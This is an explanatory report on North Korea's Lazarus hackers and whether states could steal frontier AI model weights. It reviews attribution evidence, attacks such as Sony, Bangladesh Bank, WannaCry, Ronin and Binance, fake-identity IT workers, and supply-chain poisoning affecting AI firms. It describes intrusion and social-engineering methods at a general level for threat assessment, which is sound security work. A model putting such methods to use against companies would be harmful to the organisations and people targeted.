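# North Korea's Lazarus Group as evidence that states could steal AI model weights

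## The Lazarus Group, model weights and the argument that connects them

The Lazarus Group is a name for hackers who work for the North Korean state. The US government blames them for the attack that wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and a series of more recent cryptocurrency thefts, including one from the Ronin network in 2022. Writers on AI security cite operations like these when they argue that AI companies should guard their models against governments as well as ordinary criminals. The American research organisation RAND (2024) used WannaCry as an example of what attackers can do with a flaw in common software, and listed North Korea's spending on hacking as one indication of how much states invest in such work.

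### What a thief can do with model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The architecture is the fixed plan for the calculation that uses those numbers, which sets how many layers of arithmetic there are and how each feeds the next. Anyone with both, and enough computing power, can run the model without going through the company that made it.

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those are 2024 estimates for models that are now old, but the gap between the two costs makes theft attractive. A thief who has the weights avoids paying for training, data collection and research, and needs only the model's architecture and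 enough computing power to run it. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights. It is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

A company can also monitor customers who use a model on its own computers and cut them off, but it can't do this to a thief running a copy elsewhere. A stolen copy keeps the refusals the company trained into it, though further training can remove them. Computing power is harder for some thieves to get than RAND's price per token suggests, because that price assumes access to suitable chips, which heavy sanctions make harder for North Korea to obtain.

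Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights, though the copy loses value as newer models overtake it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time was "irreversibly leaked": a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks began with people who had legitimate access, so they show that a leak is permanent but are not examples of state theft.

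Besides weights, AI companies have know-how worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the know-how behind better models, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. Weights, by contrast, form a single, very large digital object. RAND assumed that frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, and expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

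### One name for several units

Private security companies, including Symantec, Novetta and BAE, gave the name Lazarus to whoever had carried out the Sony and Bangladesh attacks. They inferred the group from the traces its hackers left, so the name may not correspond to any office in Pyongyang. The U.S. Treasury Department (2023) places the group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), which it describes as North Korea's primary intelligence bureau and the main body responsible for the country's hacking. Treasury has also sanctioned offices inside the RGB. OCCRP's *U.S. and South Korea Sanction North Korean Cybercrime Bureaus* names two of them, the Technical Reconnaissance Bureau and its 110th Research Center, and links both to Lazarus operations.

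Outsiders have never agreed on the group's boundaries. When Treasury sanctioned Lazarus in September 2019, it also sanctioned Bluenoroff and Andariel. *OFAC targets North Korean state-sponsored cyber attackers* (2019), a note from the law firm Willkie, describes these two as Lazarus subgroups. Other analysts used the name APT38 for the hackers who robbed banks. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a capable intruder who stays for a long time.

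*Beyond Lazarus*, which Sekoia wrote with the security company Kudelski Security in September 2026, is the most recent attempt to sort this out. It divides the former Lazarus umbrella into six clusters. *North Korea's Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet and Famous Chollima. APT38 probably became CryptoCore and Jade Sleet, which both now target cryptocurrency and blockchain companies. Moonstone Sleet combines espionage with ransomware. Famous Chollima stands out for its links to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Andariel, a Lazarus subgroup in 2019, is now classified as a cluster separate from these six.

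The FBI blames the largest cryptocurrency thefts on activity it calls TraderTraitor. That name is not on the list, but Microsoft calls the same hackers Jade Sleet.

The analysts grouped the clusters by technique and type of operation, so these too may not match the regime's own organisation chart. Sekoia adds that Pyongyang keeps reorganising its hacking units, partly to stop any of them from building up independent power, and that the RGB now goes by the initials GRIB. "Lazarus" is therefore not one attacker with one set of skills. The people who destroyed Sony's files may have had little to do with those who steal cryptocurrency today, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI companies face a single opponent with the combined abilities of every unit.

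### How investigators tied the attacks to North Korea

Attribution means using technical and intelligence evidence to judge who carried out an attack. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in December 2014, within weeks of the attack, and published little of its evidence. Some security researchers were unconvinced. They pointed out that hackers can obtain malware written by others and route traffic through almost any country. A few thought a disgruntled former employee was a more likely culprit.

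In June 2018, the FBI agent Nathan Shields swore an affidavit of more than 170 pages in support of the U.S. Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants, covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and had sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

Part of the case concerns a table of 75 short codes. Three samples of a backdoor used against Sony contained the table but never used it, as did malware from two Asian banks. An early version of WannaCry used the table to disguise its traffic as an ordinary encrypted connection. Shields concluded that the programmers had built all of these from one private library of source code and had left the unused table in by accident. This answers the objection about copied malware fairly well. A copyist usually has only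 the finished program, and substantial additions tend to break it, while taking it apart and rebuilding it leaves visible differences. Someone with the original source code could still have copied it, and Shields allowed for that by saying that the attackers either wrote all the malware or had direct access to code that was not public.

Another of the code links is weaker because it is indirect and relies on a sample that an unidentified person uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware repository. That sample shared an unusual file-deletion routine with malware from Bangladesh Bank and a framework with a worm found at Sony.

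The reuse of accounts is harder to dismiss. The hackers used the same Facebook account to research banks in Bangladesh and employees of AMC Theatres, a cinema chain due to show *The Interview*, Sony's comedy about killing North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. One person or team was evidently interested in both targets. As for the theory of a disgruntled employee, examiners found a spearphishing email, a deceptive message tailored to its recipient, on a Sony employee's hard drive. It was dated 25 September 2014, two months before the attack became visible, and it led to malware that gave outsiders a way in. Shields wrote only that this "appears" to be how the hackers entered, because they had overwritten too much data for anyone to fully reconstruct what they did.

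The FBI also linked the hackers' activity in 2014 and 2015 to four of the 1,024 internet addresses assigned to North Korea. In March 2016 that activity moved to four others, each higher than the old one by the same amount. This looks more like one office renumbering its network than several impostors borrowing addresses. However, the FBI counted connections that ran from North Korea through an intermediary service as North Korean, and outsiders cannot check the login records. The code is easier for them to check, since some samples are in public repositories and private companies had reported the overlaps independently.

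The evidence against Park himself comes mainly from links between email accounts. Park worked for Chosun Expo, a front company connected to a North Korean hacking organisation sometimes called Lab 110, and used several email accounts under the name Park Jin Hyok. One of these was the only account with permission to open an encrypted file stored by "Kim Hyon Woo". That name was an alias, and the FBI tied its accounts to the targeting of both Sony and Bangladesh Bank. Shields acknowledged that other people may have used Park's accounts too. The affidavit is therefore stronger evidence that a North Korean state team was responsible than that Park personally carried out any particular act.

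Later U.S. sanctions and charges widened the accusation, but no court has tried the evidence. In September 2019 the Treasury Department sanctioned Lazarus, Bluenoroff and Andariel because of their relationship to the RGB. A grand jury then charged Park, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il in the U.S. Justice Department's *Indictment* (2020), which prosecutors unsealed in February 2021. It describes all three as members of RGB units and accuses the hackers of trying to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion, mostly for the regime and at times for themselves. The department's announcement, *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021), treats Lazarus and APT38 as parts of a single conspiracy. Sanctions are an administrative decision, and an indictment needs only probable cause. A trial is unlikely soon, since AP's *North Korean programmer charged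 in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that Park was believed to be in North Korea when the first charges became public.

North Korea denies all of it. In its first response to the Sony accusation, a spokesman quoted in AP's *NKorea denies Sony hack, calls it ‘righteous deed’* sounded almost admiring of the attack but rejected responsibility, suggesting that sympathisers might have done it. *North Korea says it did not hack Sony* (Kim and Holland, 2014) reports that later that December the foreign ministry called the charge "groundless slander" and proposed a joint investigation with the United States, which Washington did not take up. The Washington Times (2018) reported that after Park was charged in 2018, a ministry official told state media that he was "a non-existent entity". In May 2026, DW reported that Pyongyang was still dismissing American accusations of cybercrime as "absurd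 slander". None of these statements addresses the shared code or the accounts. North Korean responsibility for the Sony attack is well supported by the public evidence, and the doubts of 2014 were reasonable mainly because so little of that evidence was available then.

### The argument in five steps

Writers who move from these cases to AI companies rarely spell out every stage. Set out in full, the argument runs:

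1. States attack private companies for gain.
2. They succeed, even against well-funded victims.
3. Model weights are worth as much to them as the things they have stolen before.
4. AI companies will therefore face attackers of this kind.
5. AI companies therefore need defences built to stop the most capable attackers.

Case reports can establish that states rob companies and that the robberies work (steps 1 and 2). The U.S. Treasury Department counted more than $3 billion diverted by North Korean schemes in three years, according to AP's *US sanctions North Korean bankers accused of laundering stolen cryptocurrency* (2025), and says the proceeds pay for nuclear weapons. Case reports cannot give a success rate, because failed break-ins seldom become news. The charges against Park do include some failures. The FBI found no evidence that the hackers got into AMC's systems, and the U.S. Justice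 Department's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* records unsuccessful attempts on the defence company Lockheed Martin.

Bank robberies do little to show whether weights are worth as much as past targets (step 3). Stolen cryptocurrency can be spent once it is laundered, but stolen weights earn nothing until someone puts them to use or finds a buyer. The attempts on defence contractors are a better precedent because the hackers were after information, and the U.S. Justice Department lists gathering strategic information among their motives. However, their interest in missile systems does not establish that they are interested in language models.

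The value of model weights also doesn't show by itself that the attackers will try to steal them (step 4). A state that wants a capable model can use one that has been openly released, or it can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities without needing its weights. Stealing weights also differs from the cryptocurrency theft that North Korea's hackers are used to, because the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet is a short string of characters, whereas a frontier model is terabytes of data that someone has to move out unnoticed. Settling whether the hackers will try requires evidence of what they are doing around AI companies.

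The call for the strongest defences (step 5) is a separate claim about how much protection is enough. One could accept every earlier step and still conclude that AI companies need only be secure against North Korea. Justifying the strongest defences requires showing either that North Korea is among the most capable attackers or that more capable states will attack too. If a poor and isolated country can do this, a rich one could as well, but whether it would try depends on its own aims, which the Lazarus cases don't reveal.

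The spending figures that RAND collected give the argument little support on North Korea's own rank. RAND lists $400 million to $800 million for North Korea, from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings, compared with at least $3.7 billion that the US Defense Department set aside for cyber operations in 2020. On these numbers, North Korea was spending roughly a tenth to a fifth of the American amount, though budgets are a crude measure of skill and programmers in Pyongyang are presumably paid little.

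## Case reports: what the group stole or destroyed, and how

The attacks North Korea's hackers have carried out are a better guide to their skill than the regime's spending on them. The fullest public account of their early operations is still the FBI affidavit that the U.S. Justice Department filed in 2018, which covers Sony, Bangladesh Bank and WannaCry. The public record of the cryptocurrency thefts since then is mostly short FBI notices and statements by the victims, who have an incentive to call an attack sophisticated.

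### Sony Pictures, 2014

The hackers set their first bait in September 2014, when they posted links on the Facebook pages of *The Interview* and its actors, promising nude photos of celebrities. The links led to a screensaver that showed pictures of a model while it installed a backdoor. The FBI found no sign that anyone inside Sony's network clicked on the links.

The email of 25 September that probably let the hackers in was more convincing. It used the name of a real executive at a real business and included a link to a program disguised as advertising clips. Between 26 September and 6 October, Sony computers connected seven times to an address in China that the program was built to contact.

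The hackers then spent about two months inside the network, mapping it. Their malware contained the names of roughly 10,000 Sony computers, and they seem to have written five scripts specifically for the company's Unix or Linux machines. On 21 November they emailed executives to demand money. Three days later, staff who logged in saw a threatening message, and the malware played a recording of gunshots and a scream. It also overwrote the hard-drive records that a computer needs to start up and find its files. Thousands of machines stopped working, and Sony took between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations off the internet to contain the damage.

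The Sony attack is the closest of the operations described here to copying model weights, because it is the only one in which the hackers took a large body of data. It is unclear how much they took, and the affidavit gives no total. In their message, the hackers claimed "all your internal data", and press reports at the time repeated their claim to have taken as much as 100 terabytes. As proof, they published long lists of files from hundreds of servers. Sony confirmed that the lists matched files it held, but this shows only that the hackers could see the files, not that they copied them. Sony could verify the theft only of material the hackers released, including confidential financial records and a pre-release copy of the film *Annie*. The hackers never released *The Interview*, although a copy was on a server they had broken into, so what they published may not match what they took.

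Sony learned of the theft because the thieves announced it. Investigators later used connection logs to determine when the data had left, but such logs are of little use to a company unless someone reads them in time. A film studio presumably moves large video files every day, so an unusual transfer would have been harder to spot there than on a server that holds only model weights. Sony eventually released *The Interview* online and in a few cinemas, but it could not recall the files that were already public.

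### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

The hackers were looking up banks in Bangladesh by 7 October 2014, while they were still inside Sony's network. On 29 January 2015 they used one account to send ten emails to 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as job applicants and linking to a supposed résumé. They sent more in February, and users of at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had installed a backdoor that disguised its traffic. In May someone opened accounts in the Philippines under fake names to receive the stolen money.

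The hackers did not move the money for another nine months. In late January 2016 they reached the computer that connected the bank to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They tried to log in at least four times. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange they were also attacking, which the FBI took to be a mistake by people running several break-ins at once.

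The hackers used the bank's own system to send orders telling the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay money out of Bangladesh Bank's dollar account. The orders looked authentic because they came from that system, so the hackers did not need to compromise SWIFT itself. At the banks they robbed, they also used malware that interfered with the printed confirmations and database records that might have alerted staff.

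The orders totaled nearly $1 billion, of which the hackers stole $81 million. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it, and the rest never left New York. The thieves laundered the $81 million through bank accounts, a money-transfer business and casino junkets (agents who bring in gamblers). Most of it was still missing in 2018.

More than nine-tenths of the attempted theft failed at other institutions, after the hackers had beaten the victim's own defences. A payment has to pass through banks that the thief does not control, and any of them can refuse it, whereas copying a file requires nobody else's consent. An AI company that wants a similar second check has to build one itself, for instance by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights or requiring several people to approve a transfer.

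### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. The hackers did not target particular victims or need to spend months inside anyone's network. Early versions, which appeared in February, March and April 2017, could spread only inside networks where the hackers had already stolen passwords, and they reached few victims. The version of 12 May was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it infected hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries.

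The new component was an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case in the way Windows computers share files. North Korea had not developed this exploit, known as EternalBlue. Microsoft said after the attack that it came from a collection stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in mid-April. On 9 May, three days before WannaCry struck, the security company RiskSense posted its own reconstruction of the code so that testers could check their clients' systems. Researchers at BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's makers had probably copied some of RiskSense's work, and the FBI found that someone using a North Korean internet address had been reading about how to exploit the flaw.

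Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak and two months before the attack, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day (a flaw the vendor has not yet fixed). The worm spread among computers that lacked the patch, including some running versions of Windows so old that Microsoft did not at first provide one. In England, at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services were infected or disconnected as a precaution, and the health service cancelled 6,912 appointments within a week. Victims noticed at once because the program displayed its ransom demand. Paying seldom helped, since the program could not automatically match a payment to the key that would unlock the victim's files.

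Stolen model weights could spread the way EternalBlue did. A state built the tool and kept it secret, then lost control of it, and a rival government was using it within weeks of its publication. Weights could likewise pass from a very capable thief to others who could never have broken in themselves, so the first theft is worrying even if the first thief seems unlikely to do much harm. WannaCry is much weaker evidence that North Korea could carry out that first theft. North Korea's hackers used a published exploit, possibly with help from another company's code, on computers that had missed an update. A stolen model would also be harder to counter than EternalBlue, which became less useful as more computers received Microsoft's patch, because no such remedy exists for stolen weights.

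### Ronin, Bybit and Binance

The hackers' largest known thefts since then have all been of cryptocurrency, but their methods of gaining access have changed less than their targets. In April 2022, the FBI, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and Treasury (2022) used the name TraderTraitor for a set of malicious applications disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or predicting its price. The hackers had adapted them from open-source projects and advertised them on professional-looking websites. Two years later, the FBI warned in *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) that the hackers' attempts to deceive people had become so persistent and closely tailored that even those who knew a good deal about security could fall for them.

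In March 2022 they robbed the Ronin bridge, which players of the online game Axie Infinity used to move cryptocurrency into and out of its network. A withdrawal needed signatures made with five of nine secret keys, but the game's maker, Sky Mavis, held four of the nine, so an intruder inside that one company could get four of the five signatures needed. The news site The Block later reported that the hackers had got in by sending a Sky Mavis engineer a fake job offer. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't. The Record put the loss at $600 million and reported that the FBI attributed the theft to the hackers behind TraderTraitor.

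The FBI also blamed TraderTraitor for the theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai, in February 2025. Investigators working for Bybit traced the attack to a wallet software supplier. The attackers had altered the supplier's web page so that Bybit's staff approved a different transfer from the one they saw on screen.

Around 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's own account. The break-in began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets searched for a developer tool and downloaded a compromised copy. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but by then the hackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

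In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a recruitment platform. The contact claimed to run projects for a firm that the hackers had in fact invented. The engineer went through a series of interviews, one of them by video with someone playing the firm's boss, and then received a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies.

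The June break-in deserves as much attention as the theft. Binance responded properly when it found the infected computer, but the hackers still had what they had learned about its staff. An AI company that expelled an intruder would have the same problem, because the intruder could still use the names and duties of the people with access to the weights in the next attempt.

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor within two days, far sooner than anyone could build a case like the one against Park. North Korea denied the accusation. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers had also used a self-destruct mechanism that erased tools and traces as they went. By 3 November, exchanges and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of the total. The rest was moving very fast, and the analysis company Elliptic counted about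 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage.

Binance reported that the intruders behind the theft used its internal AI tool. Security experts suspect that the hackers also used their own AI models to study their targets and deceive employees, because recent attacks have been so precise. Constantin (2026) notes in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that nobody has confirmed this. Elliptic's co-founder thought the laundering, at least, was ordinary automation supervised by people.

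Ari Redbord of the analysis company TRM Labs estimated that North Korea took roughly as much in that one evening as in the previous six years. The size of a cryptocurrency theft depends heavily on how much money the victim keeps within reach of one signing system, and Binance is the biggest exchange, so the amount stolen doesn't imply a matching jump in skill. The methods Binance describes (a poisoned download, a fake recruiter and stolen passwords) resemble those in the FBI's earlier warnings. The attack stands out for the effort the hackers put into targeting a single employee.

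### What a record of known successes leaves out

These cases show that North Korea's hackers will work on a single victim for months and that legal pressure has not stopped them. The thefts from Ronin, Bybit and Binance all came after the first US charges and sanctions.

Most of the group's failed attempts are missing from the public record, so its success rate can't be calculated. Besides the attempt on AMC, the FBI affidavit describes a break-in at a bank in the Philippines that led to no fraudulent transfer. Mammoth Screen, a British company that was developing a television drama set in North Korea, detected an intrusion and dealt with it. The unsuccessful attempts on Lockheed Martin involved repeated waves of emails in 2016 and 2017, many of them from invented recruiters. Some of the people involved were not expert hackers. In December 2015, a user linked to the Lockheed campaign asked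 on a public hacking forum for a sample phishing email that would not land in the spam folder.

Binance says that it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before one got through. One in 58 is not a reliable estimate of the attackers' success rate, because a "threat" could be anything from a single suspicious message to an intruder on an engineer's laptop. The June infection also shows that an attempt a company has stopped may be the first stage of one that succeeds.

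Leaving out the failures makes the hackers look more capable than they are, but the record also leaves out thefts that nobody detected, which makes them look less capable. Almost every operation in it came to light because the hackers announced themselves or because money went missing. Sony's attackers put a message on its screens, WannaCry displayed a ransom demand, and an exchange eventually notices that its wallets are empty. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a spy who wants to use a stolen model in secret has no reason to reveal the theft. Thefts like the one AI companies fear are therefore the least likely to appear in a list of known cases, so the absence of a known North Korean theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened.

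## Direct observation: North Korean activity around AI companies

No government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. In early December 2026, news coverage was still about whether a state could. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's five-level scale. A company at SL3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop hackers working for a government. Anthropic disputed the Financial Times's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. However, Anthropic's August risk report described state attackers who chain together new zero-days as "out of scope" for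 its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could yet meet that standard.

A company that can't reliably stop a state's hackers may also fail to notice them, and one that does notice has reasons not to disclose it. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that nearly every Fortune 500 company has hired a North Korean IT worker but that few will discuss it, because of embarrassment, legal uncertainty and fear for their reputations. A government that learned of a theft by spying on the thief might also stay silent to protect its source. The lack of public reports is somewhat better evidence against a theft for profit than against one for secret use, since selling or publishing the weights would probably reveal the theft.

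### Workers under false identities

North Korea's most widespread presence inside Western companies is through employees. These workers apply for remote programming jobs under stolen or invented identities, then control a company laptop from abroad while appearing to work locally. Fortune (2025) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found such workers at more than 320 companies in 12 months, an increase of 220%, and was investigating about one incident a day. CrowdStrike can count only the cases it learns of, so the real number is probably higher.

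In July 2025 a US judge sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for keeping employers' laptops running at her home in Arizona for North Korean workers. Prosecutors said the scheme involved more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. In another case, which the Justice Department announced in June 2025, prosecutors said a conspirator abroad had accessed files, including technical data under military export controls, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

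Some applicants have sought AI jobs. *New North Korean AI Hiring Scheme Targets US Companies* (Underhill, 2026) describes a suspected North Korean operative who tried to join a cybersecurity firm with a stolen identity and an AI-generated résumé. HEAL Security appears to describe the same case and lists the position as Lead AI Architect. It is hard to infer the motive from the job title, since AI jobs also pay well.

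Neither the defence contractor nor the cybersecurity firm trains frontier models. But the Fortune 500 includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so if Axios is roughly right, some companies that train large models have probably employed a North Korean worker. That wouldn't show that any of those workers had access to model weights.

Most of the workers seem to want wages, which the regime spends on weapons. They also steal data, which the regime uses for extortion and espionage, according to the FBI (Fortune, 2025). *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* (Chukwu, 2026) argues that the scheme has grown from salary fraud into a demonstrated insider threat. Chukwu works for a security company with an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute that someone who took the job for the salary also has a login the regime can exploit later.

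RAND calls the deliberate version of this "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets an agent hired by the target. RAND scored its feasibility on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it 1 for attackers such as crime syndicates, 3 for the ordinary operations of leading states and 5 for their top-priority operations. RAND's examples in 2024 were older spy cases. The newer cases of IT workers suggest that getting hired now takes little effort. The score of 1 would now look too low if it referred only to getting onto some company's payroll.

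A spy trying to steal model weights has a harder job than the workers, who succeed partly because almost any employer will do and they lose very little when an application is rejected. The spy would have to be hired by one of a few companies, join a team with access to the weights and then copy terabytes of data without anyone noticing. CrowdStrike's count is evidence about getting hired at ordinary companies, but it provides almost no evidence about joining the right team or copying the weights undetected.

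### Poisoned software

North Korean hackers can also get into a company through the free packages that make up much of its software, without anyone there hiring them or opening their emails. Programmers download these packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. Someone who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, and companies' automated systems may install it within minutes.

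For about three hours on 31 March 2026, two new versions of Axios, a JavaScript library that normally has more than 100 million downloads a week, contained a component that installed a backdoor. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the company's automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of these versions. That process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI.

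OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not captured the certificate, because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its intellectual property, though it did not mention weights specifically in the statement. With a stolen certificate, the hackers could have passed off a fake ChatGPT application as genuine, which is very different from copying a model. Still, a North Korean backdoor installer had run inside a frontier AI company's software production process. OpenAI blamed its own configuration error. Its system automatically accepted new versions of outside code, with no waiting period in which someone else might discover a problem.

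OpenAI named no attacker, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* connected its statement to North Korea. The attribution comes from Google and Microsoft. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) blame a group that Google calls UNC1069. They identified the backdoor as an upgrade of one the group had used before. Both backdoors present themselves as a very old version of Internet Explorer, which is unusual. The researchers also traced a connection to a VPN server the group had used. Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for hackers whose activity overlaps with UNC1069, BlueNoroff and CryptoCore. These hackers therefore fall under the old Lazarus umbrella, though they are not the TraderTraitor hackers whom the FBI blames for the Binance theft.

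In June the same hackers attacked a target closer to AI development. Mastra is a free framework for building AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. On 17 June the hackers published malicious versions of more than 140 Mastra packages from the account of a former contributor who, according to Choda (2026), still had the right to publish them. Each version installed a fake copy of a popular date-handling library. The hackers had uploaded a harmless version of the fake the day before and added the malicious code 19 minutes before the Mastra packages appeared.

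Microsoft (2026) attributed the Mastra attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence two days later. Some similarities to the Axios attack are easy to check. On Windows, both backdoors hid in a file named system.bat and started through an entry named "MicrosoftUpdate". But Google had published those details in March, so an imitator could have copied them. Microsoft also recognised servers that Sapphire Sleet had used in earlier campaigns, which strengthens its case, although outsiders can't easily verify this.

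The Mastra malware searched browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions, and Microsoft describes stealing from wallets as the group's main motive. The malware also copied browsing history and let the hackers run any command. On some machines, they installed a second backdoor that gave them lasting control. Hackers with this access to an AI developer's computer could look for more than cryptocurrency wallets, but Microsoft names no AI company as a victim and does not report that the hackers searched for models.

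The better evidence suggests that Lazarus did not compromise LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests between applications and many different AI models, although secondary reports have blamed the group. The malicious versions appeared on 24 March, a week before the Axios attack, and were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that they collected passwords and cloud credentials. It traces the break-in to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, but does not name an attacker. Larsen and colleagues attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP, and Tarre (2026), in *Google links axios attack to suspected North Korean actor*, reports that Google considers the LiteLLM and Axios attacks separate. Arghire notes reports that TeamPCP had partnered with the extortion group Lapsus$, which suggests ordinary crime.

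Mercor, which recruits experts to help OpenAI and others train their models, used LiteLLM. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor was one of thousands of firms affected. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. The Axios attack probably did not either, since compromising a library with that many users gives the hackers access to whoever installs it. OpenAI's exposure is therefore poor evidence that North Korea chose OpenAI as a target.

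Other attackers have got further into AI companies than North Korea's hackers are known to have. In May, a poisoned package from the TanStack project infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware took a limited set of credentials from internal code repositories but no other information or code. OpenAI had been introducing a waiting period for new packages since the Axios attack, but these two devices didn't have it yet. OpenAI didn't blame any state for the TanStack attack.

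In October, criminals reached the development machines of Fireworks, an AI computing provider, through a cloud supplier. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses, but that phrase is too vague to establish whether any model weights were included. If criminals seeking money can reach an AI company's development machines, a patient state team probably can too.

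### What North Korea could do with a stolen model

The malware in the Mastra attack fits North Korean hackers' record of mostly seeking money. They can launder stolen cryptocurrency through thousands of small transactions, but model weights are hard to sell. Few buyers have the computers and expertise to use a frontier model, and a buyer can't be sure that the thief hasn't sold it to others.

A second objection is that North Korea lacks computing power. That would prevent it from offering a stolen model to millions of customers, but a hacking unit needs much less. One terabyte of weights fills the memory of about 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes some additional memory. A model of several terabytes would therefore need several dozen chips. Sanctions make these hard to buy, but North Korea, whose hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, could presumably pay smugglers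 or rent machines under a false name. Running a model takes so much less computing power than training one that a country that could never build a frontier model might still be able to use one.

Free alternatives are a better reason to doubt the motive for stealing weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best are only months behind the leading commercial ones. North Korean hackers appear to know this. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, an espionage group under the same intelligence bureau as Lazarus, had set up software for running models on its own machines. The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack* (2026) says that Genians discovered this by tracking the group's infrastructure for months, and that the hackers had connected document-search tools to files they held. Genians found no evidence that the hackers had trained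 a model.

Accounts of the same findings disagree about how much Kimsuky has done with these tools. OODA Loop's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* says only that they could help automate attacks, analyse stolen material and write more convincing emails. The Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* says the group had already used them to analyse stolen documents and automate part of its attacks. Paubox suggests that Kimsuky has collected more tools than it has used. The software Kimsuky installed, including Ollama and GPT4All, can run small models on an ordinary computer, so installing it doesn't imply that the group owns many AI chips.

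Kimsuky's choice can support either side of the argument about motive. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* points out that a model on the group's own machines is beyond the monitoring and filters that AI companies use to catch misuse. Stolen weights would offer the same privacy, which suggests that the hackers would value them. But the hackers already get that privacy from a free model, so stolen weights would add only a frontier model's extra ability, and only for the months until free models catch up.

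That advantage could still be worth having. A model that is better at finding software flaws may find some before anyone has fixed them, and a few months is long enough to use them. A better model could also help the hackers carry out patient deceptions like the one they used against Binance. But it is doubtful that this would justify the effort of stealing terabytes from a guarded company, since the same hackers have been robbing exchanges with the tools they have.

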